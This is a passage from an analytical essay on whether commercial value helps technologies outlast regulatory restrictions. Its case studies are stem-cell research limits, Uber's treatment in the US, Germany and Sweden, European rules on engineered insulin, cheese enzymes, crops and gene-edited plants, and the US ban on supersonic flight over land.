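The federal limit ended before any of this was known. Congress voted to loosen it in 2006 and 2007, but Bush vetoed both bills. President Obama lifted it in March 2009, about seven and a half years after it began, so it does not count as a lasting slowdown under the ten-year test. Expected value had persuaded Congress and California voters but not Bush, who objected on moral grounds. Expected value also did not end the 1995 restriction, and the NIH still cannot fund the creation of new stem cell lines from embryos (NIH 2026).

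### Ride-hailing: customers before permission

Uber, whose app matches passengers with nearby drivers, started in San Francisco in June 2010. In its cheapest service, ordinary people drove their own cars without a taxi licence. Most large American cities limited the number of taxis, but Uber usually began operating in a city before arguing about the rules.

Thelen (2018), in *Regulating Uber*, compared how Uber fared in the United States, Germany and Sweden. In American cities, it often had enthusiastic passengers by the time officials considered restricting it. When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting the number of Uber cars, the company added a tab to its app that let passengers complain to the city government. It used similar tactics from Oregon to Virginia. Cities that resisted also risked seeming backward compared with neighbours that had accepted Uber, and some state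 legislatures overruled local officials who wanted stricter rules.

Taxi owners also had existing value to defend. The price of a New York taxi permit fell from about $1.3 million in 2014 to about $250,000 two years later. According to pressure-group theory, such large and concentrated losses should make a lobby effective, but the owners lost the political fight in most American cities.

Uber offered a service its passengers would miss before it earned profits for its investors. Ride-hailing companies around the world lost more than $7 billion in 2018, according to *What's Behind Technological Hype?* in Issues in Science and Technology. Uber did not report an annual operating profit until 2023. Investors accepted years of losses because they expected profits later. Their money helped keep fares low while the company attracted passengers, and so paid for much of the service that cities found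 so hard to take away.

Uber launched its cheap service, UberPop, in Germany in April 2014, and taxi companies went to court immediately. Uber faced an injunction within days of starting in Hamburg that July, and a court ordered a nationwide halt in September. A ruling in Frankfurt in March 2015 effectively ended the service. Few drivers had joined, so passengers faced long waits and had little reason to become loyal. The ban on unlicensed drivers has lasted more than ten years, although Uber has since grown in German cities by sending bookings to licensed hire-car firms.

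The comparison is useful because Uber had the same investors and much the same ambitions in Germany and the United States. If expected profits had decided the outcome, Uber should have been harder to keep out of Germany than it was. Uber had few passengers in Germany, but German taxi firms also had national associations that could act quickly. The taxi industry appeared in 58% of the German newspaper articles that Thelen studied, compared with 23% of the American ones. The German taxi firms might have won even if Uber had been popular there.

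Uber's experience in Sweden suggests that having users does not always protect a service from restriction. Sweden had already deregulated its taxis, so Uber gained a firmer foothold there. But taxi companies, unions and tax authorities feared that UberPop drivers would not pay tax, and appealed to Swedes as taxpayers rather than as passengers. The government eventually barred UberPop but changed the rules so that Uber could continue with licensed drivers. By 2018 the United States was the only rich democracy where the cheap, unlicensed service was thriving.

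### Supporters, disappointments and burdens of proof

Forecasts of a technology's value tend to attract a small number of highly committed supporters. Scientists, investors and patients' relatives backed Proposition 71, for example. Value already realized affects many more people, but somebody has to organize them. Uber could reach all its passengers through their phones, and Wikipedia could reach its readers through its protest page.

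A large user base doesn't guarantee that a company can overcome regulation. In May 2016, 56% of voters in Austin, Texas, rejected a proposal from Uber and Lyft to loosen the city's rules on drivers, and both companies left the city. They returned a year later, after the state legislature replaced the city's rules with weaker ones. Since the companies had lost the city vote, lobbying at the state capital probably mattered more than the size of their user base.

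Jobs and tax revenue can also make a restriction costly, though how much depends on the case. The Swedish dispute shows that a service with many customers gets little help from the treasury if officials think its workers are avoiding tax. Jobs can also exist long before a product does. The USC Schaeffer Center's *The Economic Case for Public Investment in Stem Cell Research* credits California's programme with more than 56,000 jobs and about $10 billion of added economic activity. The University of Southern California had an interest in the programme, which, according to USC Stem Cell, contributed $27 million to the university's $80 million stem-cell building. Spending $3 billion would have created many jobs whether or not the research led to a cure.

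These jobs and buildings help to explain why support for a promise can continue after disappointing results. In 2020 California's voters approved another $5.5 billion for the stem-cell agency, although the majority had shrunk from 59% to 51% after sixteen years of mostly unmet promises. The American Spectator's *California’s Billion-Dollar Stem Cell Initiatives End in Failure* gives the 51% figure. Disappointment has done more harm in other fields. Brown and Michael noted that failed expectations had severely damaged the credibility of some professions and companies in biotechnology.

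Support for a service in daily use seems less sensitive to bad news. Uber had a series of scandals in the United States, including reports of a misogynistic workplace, and faced a campaign to delete the app. Thelen found that the campaign reduced Uber's market share but apparently did not lead any city to reconsider its rules. Passengers who were angry with Uber could switch to Lyft, which needed the same permissive rules.

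When a technology's profits are only forecast, its opponents have to argue about products that do not exist, and often have only hypothetical harms to weigh against hypothetical cures. Once people are using the technology, both sides have better evidence. Opponents can point to accidents or unpaid taxes, but they have to persuade users that these outweigh a benefit users can see for themselves. German taxi firms avoided that argument by going to court, where they only had to show that Uber was breaking the law.

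This evidence suggests that the value consumers already get from a technology protects it better than expected value does when a restriction would take something away from voters. Expected value is better at raising money to get around a restriction, and can do so years before there are any customers. But two cases can't establish this, particularly because the objections were so different. A large forecast will not change the mind of someone who believes that destroying an embryo is wrong, whereas a city councillor may well accept angering some taxi owners to get cheaper taxis.

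### When to restrict a technology

If expected value is the main threat to a restriction, the best time to act is before budgets and jobs depend on a technology's promise, or after that promise has failed, and the worst time is at the height of enthusiasm. If realized value matters more, a government can still act at the height of enthusiasm, as long as few people use the product. Thelen favoured acting early in a 2019 lecture. According to STIAS, the South African institute that hosted her, she argued that countries can regulate Uber but must do so quickly, because no politician wants to take away a service people have come to rely on.

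The cases partly support both views. Germany banned UberPop when investors were enthusiastic but passengers were few, and the ban held. American nuclear power also went through a long slowdown, despite forecasts in 1973 of a vast fleet of reactors. The stem-cell limit began when hopes were high and there were no products, but researchers were recovering from it within three years.

Acting early means deciding before anyone has used a technology, when officials know least about its harms and benefits. If they wait, they may still be able to limit growth without withdrawing the service. New York did this in 2018, when it stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars but let existing drivers continue. Passengers kept the service, so they had less to protest about than under a ban.

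Slowing a technology after it has disappointed is even easier, but may achieve little. In January 2026 NIH paused approvals of new embryonic stem-cell lines and asked whether other methods, such as turning adult cells back into stem cells, could replace them. The Progress Educational Trust reported that the stem-cell scientists' professional society objected. Grassley (2026) and other senators urged NIH to make the pause permanent and close its registry of approved lines. The pause was easy to impose partly because it held back so little. Researchers had been submitting fewer lines, NIH had approved none since December 2023, and the 503 lines already on the registry remained available.

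## Europe's acceptance of engineered medicines and refusal of engineered crops

Engineered medicines and crops in Europe are a closer comparison than stem-cell research and ride-hailing. Companies have used genetic engineering to make both since the 1980s, and the same European governments and much the same public have had to decide whether to accept each. Engineered insulin is now an ordinary treatment across the continent, but farmers in the European Union (EU) grow only one engineered crop, a type of maize, mostly in Spain.

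Medicines and crops differ in more than commercial value, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. Two smaller comparisons are better matched. Germans could buy engineered insulin for more than a decade before a German factory supplied any, and European farmers are allowed to feed engineered soybeans to their animals but not to plant them.

### Insulin that Germans could buy but not make

According to *Die ungeklärten Gefahrenpotentiale der Gentechnologie* (Schmidt, 2022), Germany licensed its first engineered medicine in 1984. Regulators have judged such medicines much as they judge others, on quality, safety and whether they work. Since 1995, manufacturers have had to apply for a single EU-wide approval.

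Factories had a harder time winning approval. Hoechst, a large chemical and drug company, had made insulin in Frankfurt since 1923, and in about 1984 it sought permission to make engineered insulin there. The plant would grow bacteria in its first stage, extract a precursor of insulin from them in its second, and turn the precursor into insulin in its third. The Scientist's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire In Germany* reports that the authorities approved the second stage of the $40 million project, then reversed the decision after environmental groups objected. Hoechst's chairman called the setback "ridiculous".

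In November 1989 a court in the West German state of Hesse stopped construction of a Hoechst gene technology plant after local citizens sued. The judges ruled that nobody could build or run a plant using gene technology until Parliament specifically allowed it, the Los Angeles Times reported in *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*. Companies can normally do whatever the law does not forbid, but under this ruling Hoechst had to wait for legislation even if nobody could show that its plant was dangerous.

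Parliament passed a Gene Technology Law in May 1990, which *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European debate, calls "rather stringent". The law gave Hoechst a legal route to a permit, but a slow one. The Pharma Letter's *Hoechst Go-Ahead for Gentech Plant* (1994) reported the approval of a $66.8 million plant in June 1994, after an application that took more than two years. The company's engineered insulin received its EU marketing authorisation in February 1997, according to the EU's medicines agency (EMEA, 2000). Commercial production began in Frankfurt in 1998, about 14 years after Hoechst first applied, though it spent the last four of those years building the plant and getting the drug approved.

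Critics worried that engineered bacteria might escape. Many of them came from the anti-nuclear, environmental, peace and feminist movements, according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*. The Green Party made their case in a parliamentary question from Hensel, Garbe and Rust (1990), *Beherrschbarkeit der Umwelt- und Gesundheitsgefahren gentechnischer Produktionsanlagen, Laboratorien und gentechnisch hergestellter Produkte*. The Greens quoted officials who admitted they lacked the expertise to supervise genetic engineering plants, and said that water authorities could not test a factory's waste for recombinant DNA. They also described three other plants, planned by Behring, BASF and Grünenthal, whose applications had stalled after objectors convinced officials that the safety documents were inadequate. The national safety commission had thought a low level of containment sufficient for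 Hoechst's insulin, but the Greens replied that people who used the technology dominated the commission.

Hoechst had a lot of money at stake and knew exactly what it was losing, which should have made it an effective lobby, and it did have some influence. Hensel and colleagues complained that the government's bill would reduce the public's role in licensing, and asked whether industry associations had arranged this. But Hoechst had few allies among patients, because they could already inject engineered insulin from Eli Lilly in the United States or Novo in Denmark. The restriction shifted sales from Hoechst to its foreign rivals but did not deprive patients of a medicine.

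Imports filled the gap for other medicines too. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Sicherheit von eukaryontischen Zellkultursystemen* (1998), the German government listed six engineered blood-clotting products overseen by one of its agencies, all made abroad. The barrier to German production no longer exists. Hoechst's successor finished its third Frankfurt insulin plant in 2003, and CHEManager's *Sanofi investiert in hochmoderne Insulinproduktionsanlage in Frankfurt* (2024) reports plans to spend about €1.3 billion on another by 2029.

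### An engineered enzyme in cheese

Cheese-makers curdle milk with rennet, which traditionally comes from the stomachs of young calves. Its main active ingredient is an enzyme called chymosin. Cheese production grew faster than the supply of calf stomachs, and the alternative enzymes that companies extracted from moulds could make cheese taste bitter. In the 1980s several companies put the calf gene for chymosin into yeast, mould or bacteria, grew the microbes in tanks and purified the enzyme.

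Britain allowed engineered chymosin in 1991 and Germany in 1997. By about 2008, cheese-makers used it for an estimated 80–90% of the commercial cheese made in Britain and the United States.

Engineered chymosin gave vegetarians a cheese they could eat, but most shoppers didn't notice the change. EU rules require a label on food made *from* an engineered organism, but not on food made with an enzyme that such an organism produced. The businesses that wanted chymosin were dairies, which needed a steady supply, and enzyme companies, including large ones in Denmark and the Netherlands. Because the cheese needed no label, they never had to persuade the public to choose it.

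### How Europe came to grow a single engineered crop

In 1990 the European Community (later the EU) adopted two directives, one on the use of engineered microbes in laboratories and factories and one on the release of engineered organisms into the environment. As *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* explains, both regulated the method used rather than the properties of the resulting organism. A new genetically engineered maize therefore needed a special approval that an otherwise similar maize from ordinary breeding did not.

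A company applied to one country for approval of an engineered crop, and that country's approval covered the whole Community unless another country objected. Governments then voted on the objection, and the European Commission could decide if they failed to agree. Several crops were approved. But in 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, which damaged trust in official assurances about food. The first American shipments of engineered soybeans arrived the same year. Approvals stopped in October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block any more until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing engineered food.

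This pause became known as the de facto moratorium because no law required it. The United States, Canada and Argentina, which all exported engineered crops, challenged it at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the moratorium had caused undue delay and that national bans in six countries lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not rule on whether the crops were safe.

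By then the EU had labelling rules, and in May 2004 it had ended the moratorium by approving imports of an engineered sweetcorn. It went on to approve more engineered crops for import, but hardly any for planting. In 2014, 19 of the 28 member governments opposed an insect-resistant maize and only five supported it, and European farmers never grew it.

In 2015 the EU let countries ban an approved engineered crop from their fields for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without having to show that it was dangerous. Seventeen countries soon did so, as did Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the French-speaking part of Belgium. Most of Europe's fields had remained closed to engineered crops after the WTO ruling, and the 2015 change gave governments a firmer legal basis for keeping them out.

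The only engineered crop still grown in the EU is MON810, a maize that makes a protein toxic to the caterpillars that bore into its stems. The EU approved it in 1998. Farmers planted about 148,000 hectares in 2013, nearly all in Spain, where the pest is a serious problem. By 2023 the area had fallen to roughly 50,000 hectares. The slowdown in growing engineered crops has lasted the 28 years since approvals stopped, well beyond the ten-year test.

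### Engineered feed for European animals

Europe's livestock eat far more protein than European fields supply. In the 2024–25 season the EU imported about 14 million tonnes of soybeans and 19 million tonnes of soybean meal, most of it for feed. The main suppliers were Brazil, the United States and Argentina, where nearly all soybeans are engineered. The EU requires labels on engineered feed, but not on the meat, milk and eggs from animals that eat it.

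European politicians have protected imports of animal feed even while restricting engineered crops. In 2009 European ports turned away shipments of American soy that contained traces of maize the EU had not approved. In 2011 the EU began to tolerate traces of up to 0.1% of certain unapproved crops in feed, but it kept the stricter rule for human food.

In 2015, soon after countries gained the power to ban the planting of engineered crops, the European Commission proposed letting them ban the use of imported engineered food and feed as well. The European Parliament rejected the proposal by 577 votes to 75. Members worried about new trade barriers inside the EU and about farmers who depended on the imports. Much the same politicians had therefore let countries stop farmers from planting engineered crops, but not from using imported engineered feed.

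### What Europeans told pollsters

In the EU's 1996 Eurobarometer survey, people said whether each of several uses of biotechnology was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. The uses included putting human genes into bacteria to make medicines such as insulin, and making food keep longer or taste different. Medicines got much stronger support than food. Usefulness and moral acceptability predicted support better than perceived risk did, so many people were willing to accept some risk for a purpose they valued.

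The 2010 survey found a similar divide.

| Question in 2010 | Result |
|---|---|
| Should the development of engineered food be encouraged? | 23% agreed, 61% disagreed |
| Do you approve of gene therapy, which treats inherited disease by altering a patient's genes? | 64% approved |
| Should an apple with a disease-resistance gene from another species, such as a bacterium, be encouraged? | 33% agreed |
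| Should an apple with a resistance gene from a wild apple be encouraged? | 55% agreed |

The gap between food and medicine is probably smaller than the first two rows suggest, because the gene therapy question let people approve on condition that strict laws applied, and the food question did not. The two apple questions are a fairer comparison because both apples would have had the same use. The answers to them suggest that the source of the gene mattered to many people independently of any benefit.

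In a 2005 Eurobarometer survey, about 56% of people said they would buy engineered food if it were healthier, but only 36% if it were cheaper. Concern may have faded since then. In 2019 just 27% named engineered ingredients among the food topics that worried them most, but they could choose only five topics, so the figure is hard to compare with earlier ones.

### What the crops were worth, and to whom

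In *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2014), the agricultural economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies of engineered soybeans, maize and cotton. On average, the crops raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68%, and cut chemical pesticide use by 37%.

Profits can rise much faster than yields because costs change little. A farmer with €100 of sales and €70 of costs earns €30. If yields rise by 22% at the same price and costs rise by 3%, sales reach €122 and costs about €72, so profit rises by two-thirds to about €50.

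These averages overstate what most European farmers could expect. Klümper and Qaim found that profits rose about 60 percentage points more in developing countries, where many farmers had poor control over pests. Insect resistance also raised yields much more than weedkiller tolerance did. In some of the studies, gains attributed to the seed may have come from better farmers adopting it first. In 2016, the US National Academies found no clear sign in national figures that engineering had made American yields grow faster.

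Park, McFarlane and colleagues estimated in *The impact of the EU regulatory constraint of transgenic crops on farm income* (2011) that EU farmers would earn an extra €443 million to €929 million a year if they could plant engineered crops wherever these were useful. The EU had about 12 million farms, so the average gain would have been €37 to €77 per farm, though a maize grower with a pest problem would have gained much more and an olive grower nothing. The EU was also paying farmers over €50 billion a year in subsidies, so farm lobbies had far more money at stake in subsidies than in engineered crops.

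Economists have also estimated who receives the gains. In *Surplus Distribution from the Introduction of a Biotechnology Innovation*, Falck-Zepeda, Traxler and Nelson (2000) estimated that American farmers received 59% of the benefit from insect-resistant cotton in the United States in 1996, the gene and seed companies 26%, and American consumers 9%. In *Roundup Ready Soybeans in Argentina*, Qaim and Traxler (2005) estimated that consumers received 53% of the worldwide gain from weedkiller-tolerant soybeans in 2001, companies 34%, and farmers 13%.

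The companies' shares were several times larger than the 7% that Nordhaus estimated for a typical innovation in its first year, so small company shares can't explain why engineered crops failed in Europe. Consumers' 53% came to $652 million, or about ten cents per person worldwide, too little to notice in a food bill.

### Four explanations

Benefit to consumers, perceived risk, who could capture the value, and ease of substitution could each explain why engineered medicines succeeded in Europe and engineered crops didn't. The other European cases help to separate these explanations, and so does a tomato purée that two British supermarket chains sold from 1996, made from engineered tomatoes grown in California. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée. Shoppers bought about 1.8 million cans before the shops withdrew it in 1999, during a public outcry over engineered food.

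| Case | Benefit that final buyers noticed | Where the engineered organisms grew | Who stood to profit | Substitute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of engineered insulin in Germany | Some | Tanks abroad | Foreign drug companies | Animal insulin | Accepted |
| Hoechst's insulin plant | None beyond that of imports | Tanks in Frankfurt | A German company | Imported engineered insulin | Blocked for about ten years |
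| Chymosin | Almost none | Tanks | Dairies and enzyme companies | Scarce rennet, or mould enzymes | Accepted |
| Tomato purée | Lower price | American fields | Its British developer and supermarkets | Ordinary purée | Withdrawn |
| Soybean feed | Almost none | Fields abroad | Livestock farmers and traders | Dearer feed in limited supply | Accepted |
| Crops grown in Europe | Almost none | European fields | Seed companies and some farmers | Ordinary seed and insecticide | Mostly blocked |

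Consumer value is consistent with the polls but doesn't explain which products lasted. Chymosin and engineered feed became routine even though they gave final buyers nothing they would miss, and the purée disappeared despite offering a visible benefit. Labels may be a better explanation, because shoppers could recognize the purée and refuse it but had no such choice with a cheese or a pork chop. Where final buyers can't see the technology, what matters is demand from the dairy or the farmer.

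Perceived risk explains why Europe treats planting differently from importing. Pollen can blow into a neighbour's field, and a government can't easily recall a plant that has spread, whereas crushed soybeans don't grow. But perceived risk explains the Hoechst case poorly, because the company's bacteria would have lived in closed tanks. The explanation also holds only if people's fears differed from what researchers found. In 2010 the Commission reviewed 25 years of EU-funded research and concluded that engineered crops were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred ones.

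Protecting domestic profits does not fully explain why Europe accepted engineered medicines and refused engineered crops, since Germany let American and Danish companies sell engineered insulin while it held up a German company. However, much of the profit from crops would have gone to an American company. Dolata (2008) describes engineered seed as a fairly small market in which Monsanto had a share of about 80%, while biotechnology had become established on a large scale only in medicines. The economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman have also suggested that Europe's chemical companies had less reason to defend engineered crops because they sold the pesticides the crops would replace.

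Most of the cases fit the explanation that Europe resisted genetic engineering where substitutes were easy to find. A European maize grower can plant ordinary seed and spray against insects, a shopper can buy ordinary purée, and a German patient could use imported insulin. Livestock farmers had no equally cheap source of protein on the scale they needed, so politicians continued to allow imports of engineered feed. The main exception is engineered insulin, which Germany allowed even though animal insulin was available. The explanation can also be stretched somewhat, because almost everything has a substitute at some price. Some European dairies, for example, pay extra for feed that isn't engineered so they can advertise their milk as free of genetic engineering.

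Substitutes and perceived risk together explain the pattern better than either does alone. Governments could restrict planting with little loss because farmers had alternatives, and fear that engineered genes would spread gave them a reason to do so. This agrees with Barnett and colleagues' exemption for technologies with close substitutes, but it counts against the simple claim that slowdowns of commercially valuable technologies don't last. Almost all American maize and soybean farmers adopted engineered varieties, which is good evidence of the crops' commercial value, yet Europe's restriction has lasted for decades.

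### Gene-edited plants and the law of 2026

Newer methods, which the EU calls new genomic techniques, can change a plant's DNA at a chosen point without adding genes from an unrelated species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the rules on engineered organisms apply to plants made with these newer methods. A breeder who edited a single letter of a plant's DNA therefore needed the same sort of approval as one who had inserted a bacterial gene.

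The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) loosens Europe's restrictions on engineered crops, sorting plants by the genetic changes they contain.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those whose changes could also arise in nature or through ordinary breeding, within limits on size and number | Those with more complex changes |
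| Before sale | Officials verify that the plant qualifies | The plant needs a risk assessment and authorisation |
| Label | On seed only | On seed and food |
| National bans on planting | No longer available under the rules for engineered organisms | Still available |
| Organic farming | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The law came into force on 16 July 2026, but GMP+ International's *New EU regulation on new genomic techniques adopted* says it will apply only from 17 July 2028. The slowdown for edited plants in category 1 will end then. It will have lasted eight days short of ten years if it began with the court's ruling, or about 27 years if it began with the 2001 directive that the court was interpreting.

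Plants with genes from unrelated species, including the older engineered crops, stay under the old rules, as do edited animals and microbes (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2024, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, since revised). Edited plants designed to tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide can't enter category 1, however small the change.

There was plenty of commercial pressure for the law. ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that 30 organisations from the food and farming industries welcomed the law after more than eight years of negotiation. Jessica Polfjärd, who steered it through the European Parliament, said in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* that farmers had "long been calling for access" to the techniques. The regulation mentions competitiveness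 and the EU's "strategic autonomy", alongside drought, pesticide use and food security.

Officials also had a reason to change the rules that would have applied without any lobbying. In some cases, no laboratory test can distinguish an edited plant from one that acquired the same mutation by chance or through ordinary breeding. Inspectors therefore couldn't reliably enforce the old rules, least of all on imports from countries that already allowed edited crops. In its 2021 study, the Commission also said there was already considerable evidence on the safety of such plants.

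The traits excluded from the reform are the best evidence of what shaped it. Most of the money made from engineered crops worldwide has come from tolerance of weedkillers and resistance to insects. If proven sales had driven the reform, seed companies should have won easier rules for these traits first. Parliament instead insisted on keeping them restricted because it associated them with heavier use of weedkillers and harm to pollinators. Commercial pressure probably helped to put the subject on the agenda and keep it there for eight years, but resemblance to ordinary breeding determined which plants would get easier rules. The profits at stake were also mostly prospective, since European farmers had yet to sell these crops.

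Some businesses wanted the restrictions to stay. Organic farmers, who sell food partly on the promise that it isn't engineered, kept their ban on both categories. Other critics objected to the loss of information and oversight. Ingredients Network reported that the German consumer federation VZBV accused the Commission of "watering down" risk assessment, and a statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and plant breeders. Under the new rules, food from category 1 plants will carry no label, so it may enter the European diet much as chymosin did.

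## Supersonic flight, and whether restrictions cause low value

When EU countries gained the power to ban engineered crops from their fields in 2015, few European companies had much to lose. Governments had been holding up approvals for 17 years, and much of the research had moved abroad. The low value of the business may therefore have been a result of the restrictions as well as a reason they lasted, a possibility social scientists call reverse causation.

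Supersonic airliners raise the same doubt, because the American ban closed many of the routes on which people might have wanted them.

### Sonic booms and the American airliner

In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would develop a supersonic airliner to compete with Concorde. Boeing won the contract at the end of 1966. Its design, the 2707, would have carried more than 250 passengers at 2.7 times the speed of sound.

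The noise of supersonic flight was already a problem. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves, which merge into two sudden changes in pressure that people on the ground hear as a boom. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it stays supersonic, so on a flight from New York to Los Angeles, people in a strip about 50 miles wide would have heard it along most of the route.

In 1964 the FAA tested public reaction to sonic booms by having military jets make 1,253 of them over Oklahoma City in six months, up to eight a day. The share of residents who thought they could learn to live with eight booms a day fell from about 90% early in the tests to 73% at the end, and thousands of people filed claims for damage to their homes. The jets flew only by day, and many residents worked in aviation, so other cities might have been less tolerant. In its 2026 proposal, the FAA traced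 the ban to public backlash against tests in the 1960s and 1970s.

American officials forecast that airlines would buy about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990 if the planes had to fly below the speed of sound over land, and roughly 1,200 if they did not. By this estimate, a ban on supersonic flight over land would remove nearly 60% of the market but still leave sales of about $20 billion, at an expected price of $40 million per plane.

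Private investors seem to have doubted the forecast, since the government had to cover up to 90% of the development costs. The economist Milton Friedman argued that if the airliner was worth building, Boeing would profit from building it without a subsidy. Environmental groups campaigned against the noise and the possible harm to the atmosphere. Congress ended the funding in March 1971, when the Senate voted against it 51 to 46, and Boeing stopped work.

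The FAA adopted its ban two years later, but it had proposed one in April 1970. Supporters of the programme had also promised that the aircraft would not fly supersonically over American land. Congress therefore judged the airliner expecting that it would use its full speed only over the sea.

### Why airlines turned Concorde down

By 1967, 16 airlines had taken options on 74 Concordes. An option reserved a place in the queue for a small deposit. Airlines could give up their options later, and most did.

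| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1970 | The FAA proposes to ban civil supersonic flight over the United States |
| March 1971 | Congress ends funding for Boeing's airliner |
| October 1972 | United Airlines gives up its Concorde options |
| January 1973 | Pan Am and TWA give up theirs |
| March 1973 | The FAA adopts the ban |
| October 1973 | An Arab oil embargo begins, and the price of crude oil roughly quadruples within months |
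| January 1976 | Concorde begins to carry passengers |

The American airlines pulled out after the FAA had proposed a ban but before it adopted one, so the dates alone don't show how much the ban mattered. Pan Am's stated reasons are more useful evidence. It said that Concorde had less range, carried less and cost more to run than the new wide-body jets, and would need much higher fares. These faults would have remained without a ban. Concorde flew about 17 passenger-miles per gallon of fuel, compared with about 46 for an early Boeing 747, which was a serious weakness even before the oil embargo.

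British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, took the 14 aircraft that entered service. Development had cost the British and French governments at least £1.5 billion, or £107 million for each of those aircraft, while a Concorde's price was about £23 million. If airlines had taken up all 74 options, the development cost would still have been £20 million per aircraft, nearly its full price. With 500 sales it would have been £3 million. A ban that cuts sales therefore also raises the cost per aircraft, which can reduce sales further.

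Some people were willing to pay for speed. Concorde halved the flight time between New York and London, according to National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026). In 1997 a return ticket cost $7,995, more than 30 times the cheapest fare on the route. British Airways reportedly earned £1.75 billion from Concorde, against operating costs of about £1 billion. It made this profit because taxpayers had paid for the development and it had bought its aircraft very cheaply. British Airways and Air France retired Concorde in 2003, after a crash near Paris killed 113 people in July 2000 and air travel slumped following the attacks of September 2001.

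Concorde did lose some business because of the ban. In 1979 Braniff began flying it between Washington and Dallas, just below the speed of sound. Passengers saved only a few minutes, many seats stayed empty, and Braniff ended the service the following year. Other countries also objected to the booms. A service from London to Singapore stopped after a few flights in 1977 because Malaysia would not let Concorde fly supersonically over the Strait of Malacca.

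Even so, the ban was probably not the main obstacle. Officials had expected ocean routes alone to support about 500 aircraft, and the ban left those routes open. Airlines flew 14 Concordes, and nobody built a successor in the following decades. The comparison is rough, because the forecast was for a larger aircraft and Concorde could not cross the Pacific without stopping. A manufacturer deciding whether to pay for a better aircraft would also have considered demand on overland routes, so the ban may have changed some of those decisions.

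### Repeal after half a century

In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. The order gave the agency 180 days, according to PolicyRisk, but the FAA did not publish its proposal until July 2026. AIN (2026) reports that the FAA aims to finish this rule and a separate one on take-off and landing noise by mid-2027. Manufacturers need both rules before they can certify a supersonic airliner. The House of Representatives also passed a bill on supersonic flight in March 2026.

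The pressure for repeal came from a very small industry. The FAA counted two manufacturers developing supersonic passenger aircraft, and it had issued only four special permits for civil supersonic flight since 1973. In August 2025 it held eight listening sessions with manufacturers and trade associations, and the participants supported a gradual change. One of the two companies, Boom Supersonic, showed in February 2025 that its small test aircraft, the XB-1, could break the sound barrier without an audible boom on the ground. Its chief executive, Blake Scholl, says in Skift's *New York to London in 3 Hours?* that the company then moved quickly in Washington and won support from both parties.

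The FAA could not estimate the industry's revenue, routes or fares after repeal, and the only benefit it quantified was $2.4 million in paperwork savings over five years. Large realized profits therefore cannot explain why the government acted. Expected profits and the wish to lead other countries may have contributed, but the demonstration also weakened the original reason for the ban.

Boom's method, called Mach cutoff, relies on sound travelling faster in warm air than in cold air. The speed of sound is about 295 metres per second at cruising altitude and about 340 near the ground. As a sonic boom travels down into warmer air, it bends upwards. In still air, it turns back before reaching the ground if the aircraft flies slower than 340 metres per second, which is about Mach 1.15 at cruising altitude (340 ÷ 295). Favourable winds can raise the limit, and Boom gives a maximum of about Mach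 1.3.

These speeds are well below the Mach 1.7 at which Boom plans for its Overture airliner to fly over the sea. The table shows how long the 2,475-mile flight from New York to Los Angeles would take at each speed, ignoring wind, climb and descent.

| Speed | Time | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.85, typical of airliners now | 4.4 hours | None |
| Mach 1.15 | 3.3 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Mach 1.3 | 2.9 hours | 1.5 hours |
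| Mach 1.7 | 2.2 hours | 2.2 hours |

Under the proposed rule, passengers would save half to two-thirds as much time as they would at full speed. The rule would cap the pressure change on the ground at 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 1.9 for Concorde's boom.

NASA is developing the experimental X-59 to find a way to fly faster over land. Its long, thin shape keeps the shock waves from merging, so people on the ground should hear a soft thump. It first flew supersonically on 5 June 2026, according to NASA (2026), and Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026) reports that it reached Mach 1.4 a week later. NASA plans to fly it over several American communities, ask residents what they heard, and give the results to regulators. The FAA says the technology needs more research, so its proposal does not allow thumps above the 0.11 limit. An international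 standard for quiet booms is not due until 2031.

### What a success or failure would mean

Boom has 130 orders and pre-orders for Overture (Fortune, 2025), but the number overstates airlines' commitment. United agreed to buy 15 aircraft and took options on 35 more. It probably owes only a deposit until the government clears the aircraft to fly (Fortune, 2021). The aircraft must also meet United's own requirements before delivery (Boom Supersonic, *United Adding Supersonic Speeds with New Agreement to Buy Aircraft*). American Airlines agreed to buy up to 20 and took options on 40, and Japan Airlines pre-ordered 20. More than half of the 130 are therefore options, much like those that airlines gave up on Concorde.

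All three airlines made these agreements while the ban was in force and seemed likely to stay. This suggests they saw some value in ocean routes alone.

Established manufacturers were more doubtful. Boeing had backed Aerion, which was designing a supersonic business jet until it collapsed in 2021. In AVweb's *Boeing CEO Addresses Decision To Drop Support For Aerion*, Boeing's chief executive said the company had decided that supersonic flight would not be big enough to matter to it. Rolls-Royce left Boom's engine project in 2022, and three other engine makers declined to join, according to InternetUA's *Повернення надзвукової авіації. Прототип двигуна Boom Supersonic розкрутили до 6500 обертів* (2026). These companies knew about the ban, so their low estimates of the market may partly reflect it.

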